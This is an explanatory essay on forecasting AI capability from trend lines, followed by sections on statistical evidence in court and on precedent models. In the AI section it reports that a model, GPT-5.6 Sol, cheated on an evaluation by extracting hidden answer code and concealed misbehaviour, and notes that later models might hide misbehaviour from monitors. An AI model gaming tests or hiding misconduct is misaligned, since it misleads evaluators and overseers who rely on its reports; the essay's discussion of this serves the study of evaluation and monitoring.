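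OpenAI's records of its own research may contain an example. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

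Such a change could hide progress completely. Suppose an old agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and researchers give it four easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 50%. A new agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Because it is more capable, the researchers give it two easy tasks for every three hard ones, and its overall success rate is also 50%. The overall rate can also rise when agents haven't improved, if researchers learn to give them only the tasks they do well. In OpenAI's data, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Moving a tenth of all tasks from the second kind to the first would by itself raise the overall rate by more than five points.

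People also respond to incidents. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Someone who extended July's incident figures into the following year would have assumed companies would carry on as before.

People's response to a trend can also keep it going. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom* describes investors spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's line will keep climbing. The line may then climb partly because people expect it to. If investors lost confidence, this support would disappear, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier data points.

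### A measure that becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government tries to use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, which had tracked the rest of the economy until officials began to set targets for it. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target, because people find ways to improve the measure without improving the thing it was meant to track.

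METR's horizon has become a target, with OpenAI and Anthropic competing for higher scores, according to the Indian Express. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a score can then drift from what it is meant to measure. METR found that, on one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This can happen without developers intending it, because training that rewards a model for passing automatic tests also rewards it for cheating on them unless somebody notices.

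Even with competition, the measure has lost its value only if scores grow faster than usefulness. Naam argues that they do in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those observed in real work, puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and finds that it is widening.

Part of the gap has causes other than Goodhart's law. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work: software scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. These differences existed before anyone competed for a high score. If they made every model's time horizon 33 times shorter on real work than on the benchmark, the horizon would still grow at the same rate, and real work would lag behind the benchmark.

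We can use OpenAI's figures to check roughly whether the gap is widening. If we treat its two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, we can draw the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| Agents at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, especially for tasks much shorter than those in the data, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But the result fits Naam's finding about 80% success, and it suggests that agents completed more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. An employer who needs reliability would have seen far less progress than the usual chart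 shows.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work*, found a similar shortfall when six models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them held the top places on Epoch's index of capabilities.

### Trends against experts and causal stories

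Trends can fail in many ways, but the record of the alternatives, asking specialists or reasoning from causes, is not encouraging. In early 2025, one plausible argument was that AI would soon improve much faster because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ryan Greenblatt had found such arguments reasonably compelling, and wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that they might have implied a horizon of eight hours by August. Developers did expand the training, but the expected jump in progress did not follow.

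Extending the past trend gave a much more accurate forecast than the causal argument. METR estimated at the time that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Greenblatt gives a historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, which implies about 96 minutes for the leading model in August. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes, so the trend forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4, while the causal argument's forecast was too high by a factor of 3.5.

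Experts have also erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is limited to benchmarks, where trend lines have their best record, so it does not show that the same experts underestimate how much AI will change employment or medicine.

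The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has stayed close to its trend. Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's own estimate, from its internal version of the index, of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. After a year, the difference amounts to about two months of progress. Marcus points out that even Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when it reached the top of METR's chart, was not far off the index's trend.

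A trend can persist because many separate causes contribute to it. If one method of training stops yielding gains, developers turn to another, and overall progress may change little. A causal explanation usually covers only one of those methods and leaves out what would replace it. Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a computer chip, lasted for over 50 years while the technology behind it changed many times. Yet in 1975 Gordon Moore lengthened his projected doubling time from one year to two. That change reduces the projected growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

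The AI trend may already have changed similarly, but in the opposite direction. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic that included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A trend fitted to public models would have missed this acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason.

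The causal theory that AI would speed up AI research correctly predicted an acceleration, but many who took it seriously underestimated its size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much of a speed-up and that Greenblatt had forecast one of between 1.15 and 1.3 times. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how long the faster rate can last.

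A reasonable forecaster would start from the trend and move away from it when she has direct evidence that a cause has changed. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic produced such evidence, while the argument about reinforcement learning in early 2025 was only a reason to look for it.

### From capability to risk

Even a perfect forecast of capability would not be a forecast of harm. For deliberate misuse, the number of harmful successes is

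people with access × share who attempt misuse × share of attempts that get past safeguards × chance of success.

A capability trend describes only the last factor. Suppose a million people can use a model and one in 10,000 of them tries to commit a certain crime with it.

| | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Chance of success | Successful crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
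| Model four times as likely to succeed | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| The same, with better safeguards | 100 | 1% | 40% | 0.4 |
| The same, with ten times as many users | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 40 |

The increase in capability is the same in the last three rows, but the number of crimes differs by a factor of 100. Further increases in capability also stop mattering once the chance of success reaches 100%, while the number of users can keep growing.

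Capability is most informative about risk when it is low. If no model can do something, nobody can misuse a model to do it, however many people have access or bad intentions. METR relied on this reasoning when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and therefore did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. A capability trend can help estimate when such a judgement will stop being true. After that, the amount of harm depends on other factors, such as access and intent.

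The number of accidents depends on how much people use the systems and how the systems tend to behave. At OpenAI, agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If agents had become half as likely to cause an accident in each hour of work, accidents per researcher would still have risen more than fivefold.

How a system tends to behave is harder to project than what it can do, because a falling count of bad behaviour could mean either that the system behaves better or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model did so, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could be hiding their misbehaviour better. Evaluators would need deep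 access to the developer's internal systems to find out which explanation was true.

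## Statistical proof in court without evidence about the individual case

One night in February 1941, a bus forced a woman named Smith to swerve on Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run a bus line on that street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that she did not have enough evidence for the case to go to a jury, because private and chartered buses could use the street too. The court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her, but a jury would have needed an actual belief, derived from evidence, that the bus was Rapid Transit's.

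The case became the model for a long-running puzzle about naked statistical evidence, which is the use of group frequencies to prove something about an individual case without evidence specific to it.

### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three invented cases, which legal scholars and philosophers devised in the 1970s.

| Case | Known facts | Probability that the defendant is responsible |
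|---|---|---|
| Blue bus | A bus ran down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind. Blue Bus owns 80% of the town's buses and Red Bus owns the rest. | 80% |
| Gatecrashers | Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 499 paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. | 50.1% |
| Prison yard | Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 killed a guard and one took no part. Nobody knows which one. | 99% |

Mrs Brown sues Blue Bus, the rodeo's organisers sue one of the spectators, and a prosecutor charges one of the prisoners. Both civil claims are more likely true than not, which is the usual standard in civil cases. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which scholars who quantify it often put at 90% or 95%. Yet most people think all three defendants should win.

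The real Smith had a somewhat better case than Mrs Brown, because there was evidence about the particular night as well as about who usually ran buses there. According to Rapid Transit's timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run that included Main Street, travelling in the opposite direction to Smith. One of its buses should therefore have been on that run at one o'clock.

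The common reaction seems odd if only accuracy matters. If a court convicted all 100 prisoners, it would punish one innocent man. If it convicted 100 people in separate trials, each on the testimony of a witness who is right 95% of the time, it would punish about five innocent people. The gatecrasher case is much closer, because holding every spectator liable would produce 499 wrong verdicts and holding nobody liable would produce 501.

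People are reluctant to find a defendant liable on statistics alone, even when they judge the probability correctly. In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, participants accepted that Blue Bus was about 80% likely to be responsible, but most would not hold it liable. They were much more willing to hold it liable when other kinds of evidence led them to the same probability.

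### A causal link between the fact and the evidence

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that statistics of this kind lack a causal connection to the disputed fact. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines a lawsuit against Red Cab, which, judging by its share of the town's taxis, is 60% likely to have operated the taxi that caused an accident. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its colour probably caused him to say so. But the accident did not cause Red Cab's share of the town's taxis. A verdict based on that share could be correct only by luck, which is Thomson's central complaint according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare.

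Most ordinary evidence meets Thomson's requirement. A burglar causes his fingerprints, and a motive can help to cause a crime. But a court cannot tell in advance whether the causal link exists. If the taxi was green and the witness misremembered it as red, a red taxi did not cause his report. Before the verdict, the court has only a probability that the taxi's colour led to the testimony. If that probability is 80%, it is hard to see why it should count for more than an 80% share of the buses. A defender of Thomson could answer that the court can at least examine facts about the witness, such as his eyesight and where he stood.

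### Whether the evidence would have been different

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the feature missing from statistical evidence is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would not have held it if it were false. If a Red bus had hit Mrs Brown, Blue Bus would still own 80% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still blame Blue Bus. A witness with good eyesight would probably have told the court that the bus was red.

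Philosophers have long used sensitivity to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however poor its chances. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argued that insensitive evidence gives people no reason to obey the law. They did not think that courts should pursue knowledge for its own sake, especially if that led to more wrong verdicts.

Suppose a rodeo ticket costs $10 and a court orders every spectator to pay $30 because most of them sneaked in. A person who bought a ticket has then spent $40 and a gatecrasher $30. Raising the penalty wouldn't give anyone a reason to buy a ticket, because ticket buyers would pay it too. If the organisers instead rely on a witness who correctly identifies 80% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuses 20% of those who paid, a person who buys a ticket can expect to spend $16 (10 + 0.2 × 30), which is less than the $24 (0.8 × 30) a gatecrasher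 can expect to spend.

Relying on statistics alone in the blue bus case would also give Red Bus less reason to hire careful drivers. If the town has 100 accidents a year with unidentified buses, Blue Bus would pay for all 100, although it probably caused about 80, and Red Bus would pay for none.

This is a good argument against a general policy of deciding cases on such figures, but it doesn't fully explain the reaction to a single case. Suppose the rodeo has closed for good and the court keeps its verdict secret, so no future spectator could respond to it. Ordering a spectator to pay because 501 of the 1,000 people around him did not pay still seems unfair.

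### Errors that call for an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith argued in 2018 that evidence is strong enough for a verdict only if an error would call for an explanation. If a witness swore that she saw the defendant climb the fence but he had in fact paid, there must be an explanation, perhaps that she lied or the light was poor. If the court relied on the number of gatecrashers, 501, and the defendant had paid, nothing would need explaining, because he was one of the 499 who paid.

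This view faces its hardest cases when police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have almost no other evidence. A coincidental match needs no special explanation, so Smith treats such evidence like the gatecrasher figures. Some American appeal courts have nevertheless upheld convictions that rest on a match alone. A Missouri judge considered a match sufficient if the chance that someone else had left the DNA was one in a quintillion and the amount and location of the DNA ruled out casual contact.

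Smith's caution is easier to agree with when the figures are less extreme. If one person in 100 million has a certain profile, a country of 330 million people should contain about three matching people besides the culprit. If everyone in the country were equally likely to be the source before the match was known, the match alone would leave only about a one in four chance that the defendant was the source.

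Being able to explain every error also doesn't make errors rare. If a witness is wrong 30% of the time, always because of bad light, three in ten verdicts based on his word are still wrong.

### Missing evidence

The simplest account is that the plaintiff should have brought more evidence. Mrs Brown could have asked for the companies' routes and repair records, and a court may wonder why she didn't. David Kaye argued in 1979 that such a gap should lower the probability itself. Suppose that when a Blue bus is at fault, an injured person who looks for further evidence against the company finds some 90% of the time, and that when a Red bus is at fault she never does. If Mrs Brown has looked and found nothing, the probability that Blue Bus was responsible is

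(0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 29%.

Her claim now fails under the ordinary civil standard, so the court needs no special rule about statistics. Nance, who defended the use of judgement in choosing reference classes, reaches a similar result without changing the probability. He would have the defendant win whenever the case lacks evidence that a court could reasonably expect.

This explains the blue bus case well and probably the real Smith case too. It doesn't explain the prison yard example, where nobody failed to collect evidence because, by stipulation, there was none to collect. People are no more willing to convict when they are assured that no further evidence will ever turn up.

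### Whether all evidence is statistical

Legal probabilists, who defend the use of probability in court, argue that evidence about an individual case is also statistical. A juror who trusts a witness puts that witness in a class, such as people who saw the event in good light and have no reason to lie, and relies on her experience of how often people in that class are right. A fingerprint examiner does the same with prints. On this view, the preference for witnesses is a harmful prejudice, since psychologists have repeatedly shown how unreliable eyewitnesses can be.

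Courts also rely on bare probabilities more often than the puzzle suggests. The doubling-of-risk rule lets a claimant use group rates to show that a chemical caused his illness. *Liability for Possible Wrongs* cites the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, under which a court can infer negligence merely because a certain kind of accident happened. According to the article, many courts applying the doctrine in its usual form require only that accidents of that kind result from negligence just over half the time.

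In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue makers of a drug that her mother had taken in pregnancy, although she could not show which company had made the doses her mother took. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market. Under this rule, Blue Bus would pay 80% of Mrs Brown's damages and Red Bus 20%. Over many accidents, each company would pay for about as much harm as it had caused, provided that the two companies' buses were equally dangerous.

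Some probabilists still use probability theory but base the verdict on the likelihood ratio instead. They argue that the organisers could show the same gate count whether or not a given spectator had paid, so the ratio is one and the count is no evidence of whether he paid. Christian Dahlman has objected that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above one.

The probabilists seem right that no sharp line separates statistical evidence from other evidence, but that doesn't show that a percentage is enough for a verdict. A witness and a market share can both support a probability of 80%, but lawyers can test the witness much more thoroughly through cross-examination, and his answers might greatly raise or lower that figure.

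### The taxi problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a similar case in the 1970s and early 1980s to study how people treat base rates. Two companies run a city's taxis, of which 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. One night a taxi hits someone and drives away. A witness says it was Blue. The court tests him in similar conditions, and he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time.

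In 100 such accidents, we would expect 15 to involve Blue taxis, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. He would also call 17 of the 85 Green taxis Blue. The probability that the taxi was Blue is therefore 12/(12 + 17), or 41%. Most people answered 80%, as though the numbers of taxis did not matter. When the story had no witness, nearly everyone used those numbers and answered 15%, so people did understand them.

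Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence so that the companies were equal in size but Green taxis were involved in 85% of accidents. The calculation still gives 41%, but the typical answer fell to 60%. They concluded that people make more use of a base rate when it seems causal. A high share of accidents suggests that Green hires reckless drivers, which could help explain this accident, whereas a high share of the city's taxis seems incidental.

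Ignoring the incidental base rate is a mistake, but people have some reason to be cautious about it. The share of accidents can be used without further assumptions, while the share of taxis gives 41% only if Blue and Green taxis are equally likely to hit someone and flee. If each Blue taxi were three times as likely to do so, there would be 45 Blue accidents for every 85 Green ones, and the probability that the taxi was Blue would rise to 36/(36 + 17), or 68%.

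The example also makes the verdicts harder to explain. A jury that believed the witness would hold Blue liable at a probability of 41%, while many of the same jurors would reject Mrs Brown's claim at 80%.

### Patterns of decisions without recorded reasons

Discrimination cases often depend on tables of decisions that don't include the reasons for them. In 1978 a Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers later relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 murder cases from the 1970s.

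| Share of defendants sentenced to death | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 4% of Black defendants and 7% of white defendants received a death sentence. These averages hide the 22% rate for Black defendants charged with killing white victims because, as with the kidney stones, they depend on the mix of cases. Most Black defendants were charged with killing Black victims, and juries seldom imposed death in those cases.

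In one of Baldus's models, which controlled for 39 nonracial factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black people. He argued that race mattered most in cases of middling severity, where juries had a real choice, and he placed McCleskey's among them. In that group, 34.4% of defendants were sentenced to death when the victim was white and 14.4% when the victim was Black. If the cases were otherwise comparable, about 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person would not have received that sentence had the victim been Black, as Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent. The relative risk is 2.4, which would satisfy the doubling rule in a claim about a toxic chemical.

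In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence 5–4. The majority assumed that the study was statistically valid, but held that it showed only a risk that race had influenced some sentences, and a smaller risk for any particular one. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he had no evidence specific to that case. His own expert had testified that the models describe average effects and that statistics cannot establish what happened in a given case.

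Ten years earlier, the same court had allowed a pattern to count for much more. A Texas jury had convicted Rodrigo Partida after a grand jury in Hidalgo County indicted him. Commissioners chose the people whom the county summoned for grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years, or 39%. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of

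√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the number of Mexican Americans summoned for grand jury service in a Texas county was about 29 standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. The Court put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

This calculation rules out chance but not an innocent cause, such as differences in education. The Court noted that Mexican Americans were still 65% of residents aged 25 and over with some schooling, and that Texas tested literacy only after the commissioners had drawn up their lists. It held that the pattern, together with a selection method open to abuse, required Texas to provide an explanation. Texas presented testimony from the judge who had appointed the commissioners, but not from the commissioners themselves, who alone could say how they chose.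 Partida therefore won, though the Court added that a state might be able to explain such a disparity in another case.

The U.S. Supreme Court followed similar reasoning in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which concerned a trucking company. Black and Spanish-surnamed people made up 9% of its 6,472 employees but less than 1% of its long-distance drivers (13 of 1,828). In Los Angeles, none of its 374 long-distance drivers was Black. Witnesses also described more than 40 instances of discrimination, so the case did not rest on statistics alone. When a Black city driver asked about long-distance work, a manager replied that he didn't feel the company was "ready for this right now."

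Once the government had proved a pattern of discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that the company had discriminated against each minority applicant it had turned down while the policy was in force. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had a lawful reason for refusing a particular applicant. The Court thought this fair because the pattern made discrimination more likely in each case, and because the company was a proven wrongdoer and knew best why it had refused someone. A month later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Court held that an employer must have a chance to rebut the statistics, for example by showing that the pattern came from hiring done before the law applied to the employer.

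The presumption in *Teamsters* did not cover employees who had never applied for long-distance work. Each had to prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated. Some drivers preferred regular hours near home, and at two California terminals city drivers earned more than long-distance drivers. Although the pattern was good evidence of why the company refused people, it did little to show which jobs its employees had wanted.

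The justices in *McCleskey* gave several grounds for treating his case differently.

| | *Castaneda* | *Teamsters* | *McCleskey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Jury commissioners in one county | One company | Hundreds of juries and many prosecutors |
| What they could consider | A short list of legal qualifications | Fitness for a particular job | Almost anything about the defendant and the crime |
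| Who could explain the pattern | The commissioners | The company | In the Court's view, nobody whom it could fairly ask |
| Who had to explain | Texas | The company | Nobody, because McCleskey had to prove bias in his own case |

Jurors may not testify about their motives, and the majority did not want to make prosecutors defend old decisions, including those of other prosecutors. The majority also found a lawful explanation in the record, since Georgia law allowed a death sentence for what McCleskey had done. It demanded "exceptionally clear proof" because criminal justice depends on discretion.

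The number of decision-makers is a good reason not to infer a single policy, as one might from one employer's choices. But hundreds of juries could each be slightly biased in the same direction without any policy. And if the law keeps reasons secret and courts then excuse a pattern because nobody can explain it, all the harm from that secrecy falls on the people whom the pattern already hurts. Prosecutors, at least, knew their own reasons for seeking the death penalty, which they did in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, compared with 32% when both were white.

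Justice Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, told his biographer after he retired that he would change his vote. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* describes a 2019 study that followed Baldus's cases to their final outcomes. Georgia executed 22 of the 972 defendants convicted of killing a white person, 17 times the rate for those convicted of killing a Black person.

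### Which objections apply to future risk

The majority in *McCleskey* suggested that the defendant's arguments belonged before a legislature. A legislator could have used the Baldus study without knowing why any one jury chose a death sentence. If she expected prosecutors and juries to keep acting as they had, she could forecast similar disparities in the next 2,000 cases.

Some objections to statistical verdicts lose their force when the question is about the future. Nobody could meet Thomson's requirement in the way an eyewitness does, because a future accident cannot cause today's evidence. Sensitivity also matters less, because the company that could not tell world A from world B would still get the expected total right, even though it would forecast the same failure rate whether or not the next input was going to fail. Whether each failure has a special explanation does not matter for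 that total either.

Missing evidence is as serious a problem for forecasts as for verdicts. A forecaster who could check whether failures share a trigger, but doesn't, is like a plaintiff who never asked for the bus company's records. Causes also matter to forecasts, though for a different reason than Thomson's. An insurer might find that owners of red cars crash more often because reckless drivers like red. If she charged extra for red cars, some of those drivers would buy blue ones, and her figures would soon be out of date. A premium based on miles driven is less vulnerable to this problem, because people who drive less to save money also reduce their risk of a crash.

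Fairness also matters if a forecast leads someone to impose a burden on a person. Kotsoglou wants the demand for specific evidence to protect personal autonomy, which a prison sentence severely restricts. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with past offenders. The judge referred to the scores, which put Loomis at high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

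In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that the risk scores used at his sentencing described a group rather than him, took account of his sex, and could not be checked because the developer kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider them alongside other information, for instance when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. She may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also warn her that they identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they rate minority offenders unfairly.

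This is more permissive than the ruling on Shonubi, in which an appeal court refused to estimate his past heroin loads from other smugglers' loads. The difference has some logic, because specific evidence of Shonubi's earlier trips could have existed, whereas no one can witness a future crime. But the harm to the individual is similar. Suppose 60% of people with a high score commit another crime within two years. If judges kept 100 of them in prison for those two years, they would prevent 60 from reoffending in that time and hold 40 who would not have reoffended. The 60% figure may also be unreliable, since researchers usually count arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

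The weakest part of the decision is its acceptance of a secret formula. In *Castaneda* and *Teamsters*, the party that could explain a pattern had to do so. The developer of Loomis's score could have explained it but did not have to. The court answered that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score, but checking it would not show him how much weight the program gave each item.

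Insurance is a milder case, because an insurer that charges someone more isn't accusing them of anything. Suppose young drivers have a 10% chance of a $10,000 crash each year and older drivers a 5% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, fair premiums for the two groups are $1,000 and $500. A careful young driver then pays for other people's crashes. If the groups were the same size and the insurer charged everyone the same, the premium would be $750, and older drivers would pay for part of the young drivers' crashes. Without information about individual drivers, some people pay for others' crashes under either scheme, whereas a court that rejects Mrs Brown's claim leaves the loss with her.

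Legislators and courts still forbid some rates based on accurate group statistics. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held the practice unlawful, since many women do not live longer than the average man. In 2011 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums on new policies. California requires car insurers to rely mainly on driving record, annual mileage and years of experience. These are plausible causes of crashes, and drivers can improve at least the first two, so the rule gives them a reason to drive carefully that premiums based only on age or sex would not.

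Most of the concern about autonomy does not apply to products, but it can still be reasonable to make the better-informed party explain a pattern. The insurer with the register of AI deployments could charge the new customer for a 12% risk unless Alder, the agent's developer, showed that most of the past incidents had a cause that does not affect the new agent. Alder could investigate this far more easily than the insurer could, and if it chose not to, she would have no reason to lower the price.

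## Following past decisions that gave no reasons

Courts in common-law countries decide new cases partly by following earlier ones, called precedents. If the earlier court published no reasons, a later judge has only the facts and the result to work from.

Someone following a past decision that gave no reasons can still draw one kind of conclusion from it. If a licensing office refused an applicant with one conviction for drunk driving, it should also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with two. Lawyers call this an argument a fortiori, because the grounds for the earlier decision apply more strongly to the new case.

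### Two models of precedent

The philosopher John Horty turned this argument into a formal model, the result model. It describes a case as a list of factors, facts that each favour one side. Horty also developed a rival, the reason model, from earlier work by Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) illustrates both models with disputes about animals on aeroplanes. The following example adds a factor to one of these disputes.

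An airline refuses to let a passenger board with his pet crocodile, and he sues for discrimination. Two factors favour the airline: the crocodile is a safety risk, and the passenger gave no notice that he would bring it. One factor favours the passenger, because the crocodile is in a cage. The airline wins.

Let W be the factors for the winning side and L the factors for the losing side, and let W′ and L′ be the factors for the same two sides in a new case. Under the result model, the new case must come out the same way if

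W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The side that won before still has all its factors, and the other side has no new ones.

The reason model replaces W with R, the factors that the court gave as its reason:

R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

Suppose the court said that the airline won because of the safety risk. The two models then give these answers.

| New case | Result model | Reason model |
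|---|---|---|
| Risk, no notice, animal loose | Airline must win | Airline must win |
| Risk, notice given, animal caged | Open | Airline must win |
| Risk, no notice, caged assistance animal | Open | Open |
| No risk, no notice, animal caged | Open | Open |

The models differ on the second case. A judge who knows only the result cannot rule out that the crocodile's owner would have won if notice had been given. The stated reason lets the judge rule this out, because the court ranked the risk above the cage without relying on notice. In the third case, the passenger needs the animal's assistance, which the earlier court never weighed. A later court may therefore "distinguish" the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference.

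With three possible factors on each side, there are 64 combinations. The crocodile case settles four of them under the result model and eight under the reason model. Each winning factor that a court leaves out of its stated reason doubles the number of combinations the case settles.

The result model has the advantage of working whatever the reason for the decision was. If one judge voted for the airline because of the risk and another because of the lack of notice, both should vote the same way about a loose crocodile, so a later court can use the precedent even though the judges had no reason in common.

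A stated reason binds more widely only if later courts respect it. Mullins shows that if they may freely reinterpret the crocodile ruling as based on the risk and the lack of notice together, R can grow until it equals W, which makes the two models the same. He argues that courts should treat such reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling, which needs its own justification.

The models also agree if the absence of a winning factor always counts for the other side. If giving notice counts in the passenger's favour, the second case in the table contains a new factor for him, so the court is free to distinguish it. But absence does not always count this way. Mullins notes that in a trade secrets lawsuit, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but the lack of a bribe does not count in the defendant's favour.

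Factors that vary by degree cause similar trouble, because a later court could nearly always point out that the new animal was slightly less dangerous. Horty found that the reason model collapsed into the result model once factors could vary this way, and proposes a repair in *Modifying the reason model*.

### Which facts mattered

Under the result model, a judge needs a complete list of factors and must know which side each one favours, but she does not need to know how heavily each one weighed. If the record of the crocodile case omits that the flight was full, a judge may wrongly conclude that the airline's case is just as strong on a half-empty flight. It can also be unclear which side a factor favours. A small animal, for example, is less dangerous but may escape more easily. A judge who does not know which side smallness favours can safely apply the precedent only to animals of the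 same size. A missing factor is a worse problem, because the judge does not know she needs to be careful.

In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed a method for finding what a case had decided. Under his method, a later court should identify the facts that the judge treated as material and connect them with the result, giving little weight to the judge's own statement of the rule. If there was no opinion, the court should treat every fact in the record as material except those of person, time, place, kind and amount.

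The objection is that a result without reasons does not show which facts the judge treated as material. Mullins accepts that the court's stated reasons may be essential to identifying them. Goodhart's presumptions give an answer, but it may be wrong. Treating the kind of animal as immaterial could extend the crocodile ruling to cats, while treating every other fact as material could prevent it from applying even to another crocodile in a stronger cage.

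### Summary rulings in the 1970s

Until 1988, federal law required the US Supreme Court to rule on many appeals that it can now decline to hear. It often affirmed the lower court's judgment in a single line, and in 1975 it held that such summary rulings bind lower courts. It then had to explain what lower courts must follow in a ruling that gives no reasons.

In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law on independent candidates. Bruce Bradley, who wanted to run for the Senate, had too few valid signatures by the deadline. A lower court ruled for him because the Supreme Court had summarily affirmed a judgment against a similar law in Pennsylvania.

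| | Pennsylvania | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline before the general election in a presidential year | 244 days | About 230 to 240 days |
| Signatures required | 2% of the largest vote for any candidate in the previous statewide election | 3% of registered voters |
| Time to collect them | 21 days | No limit |

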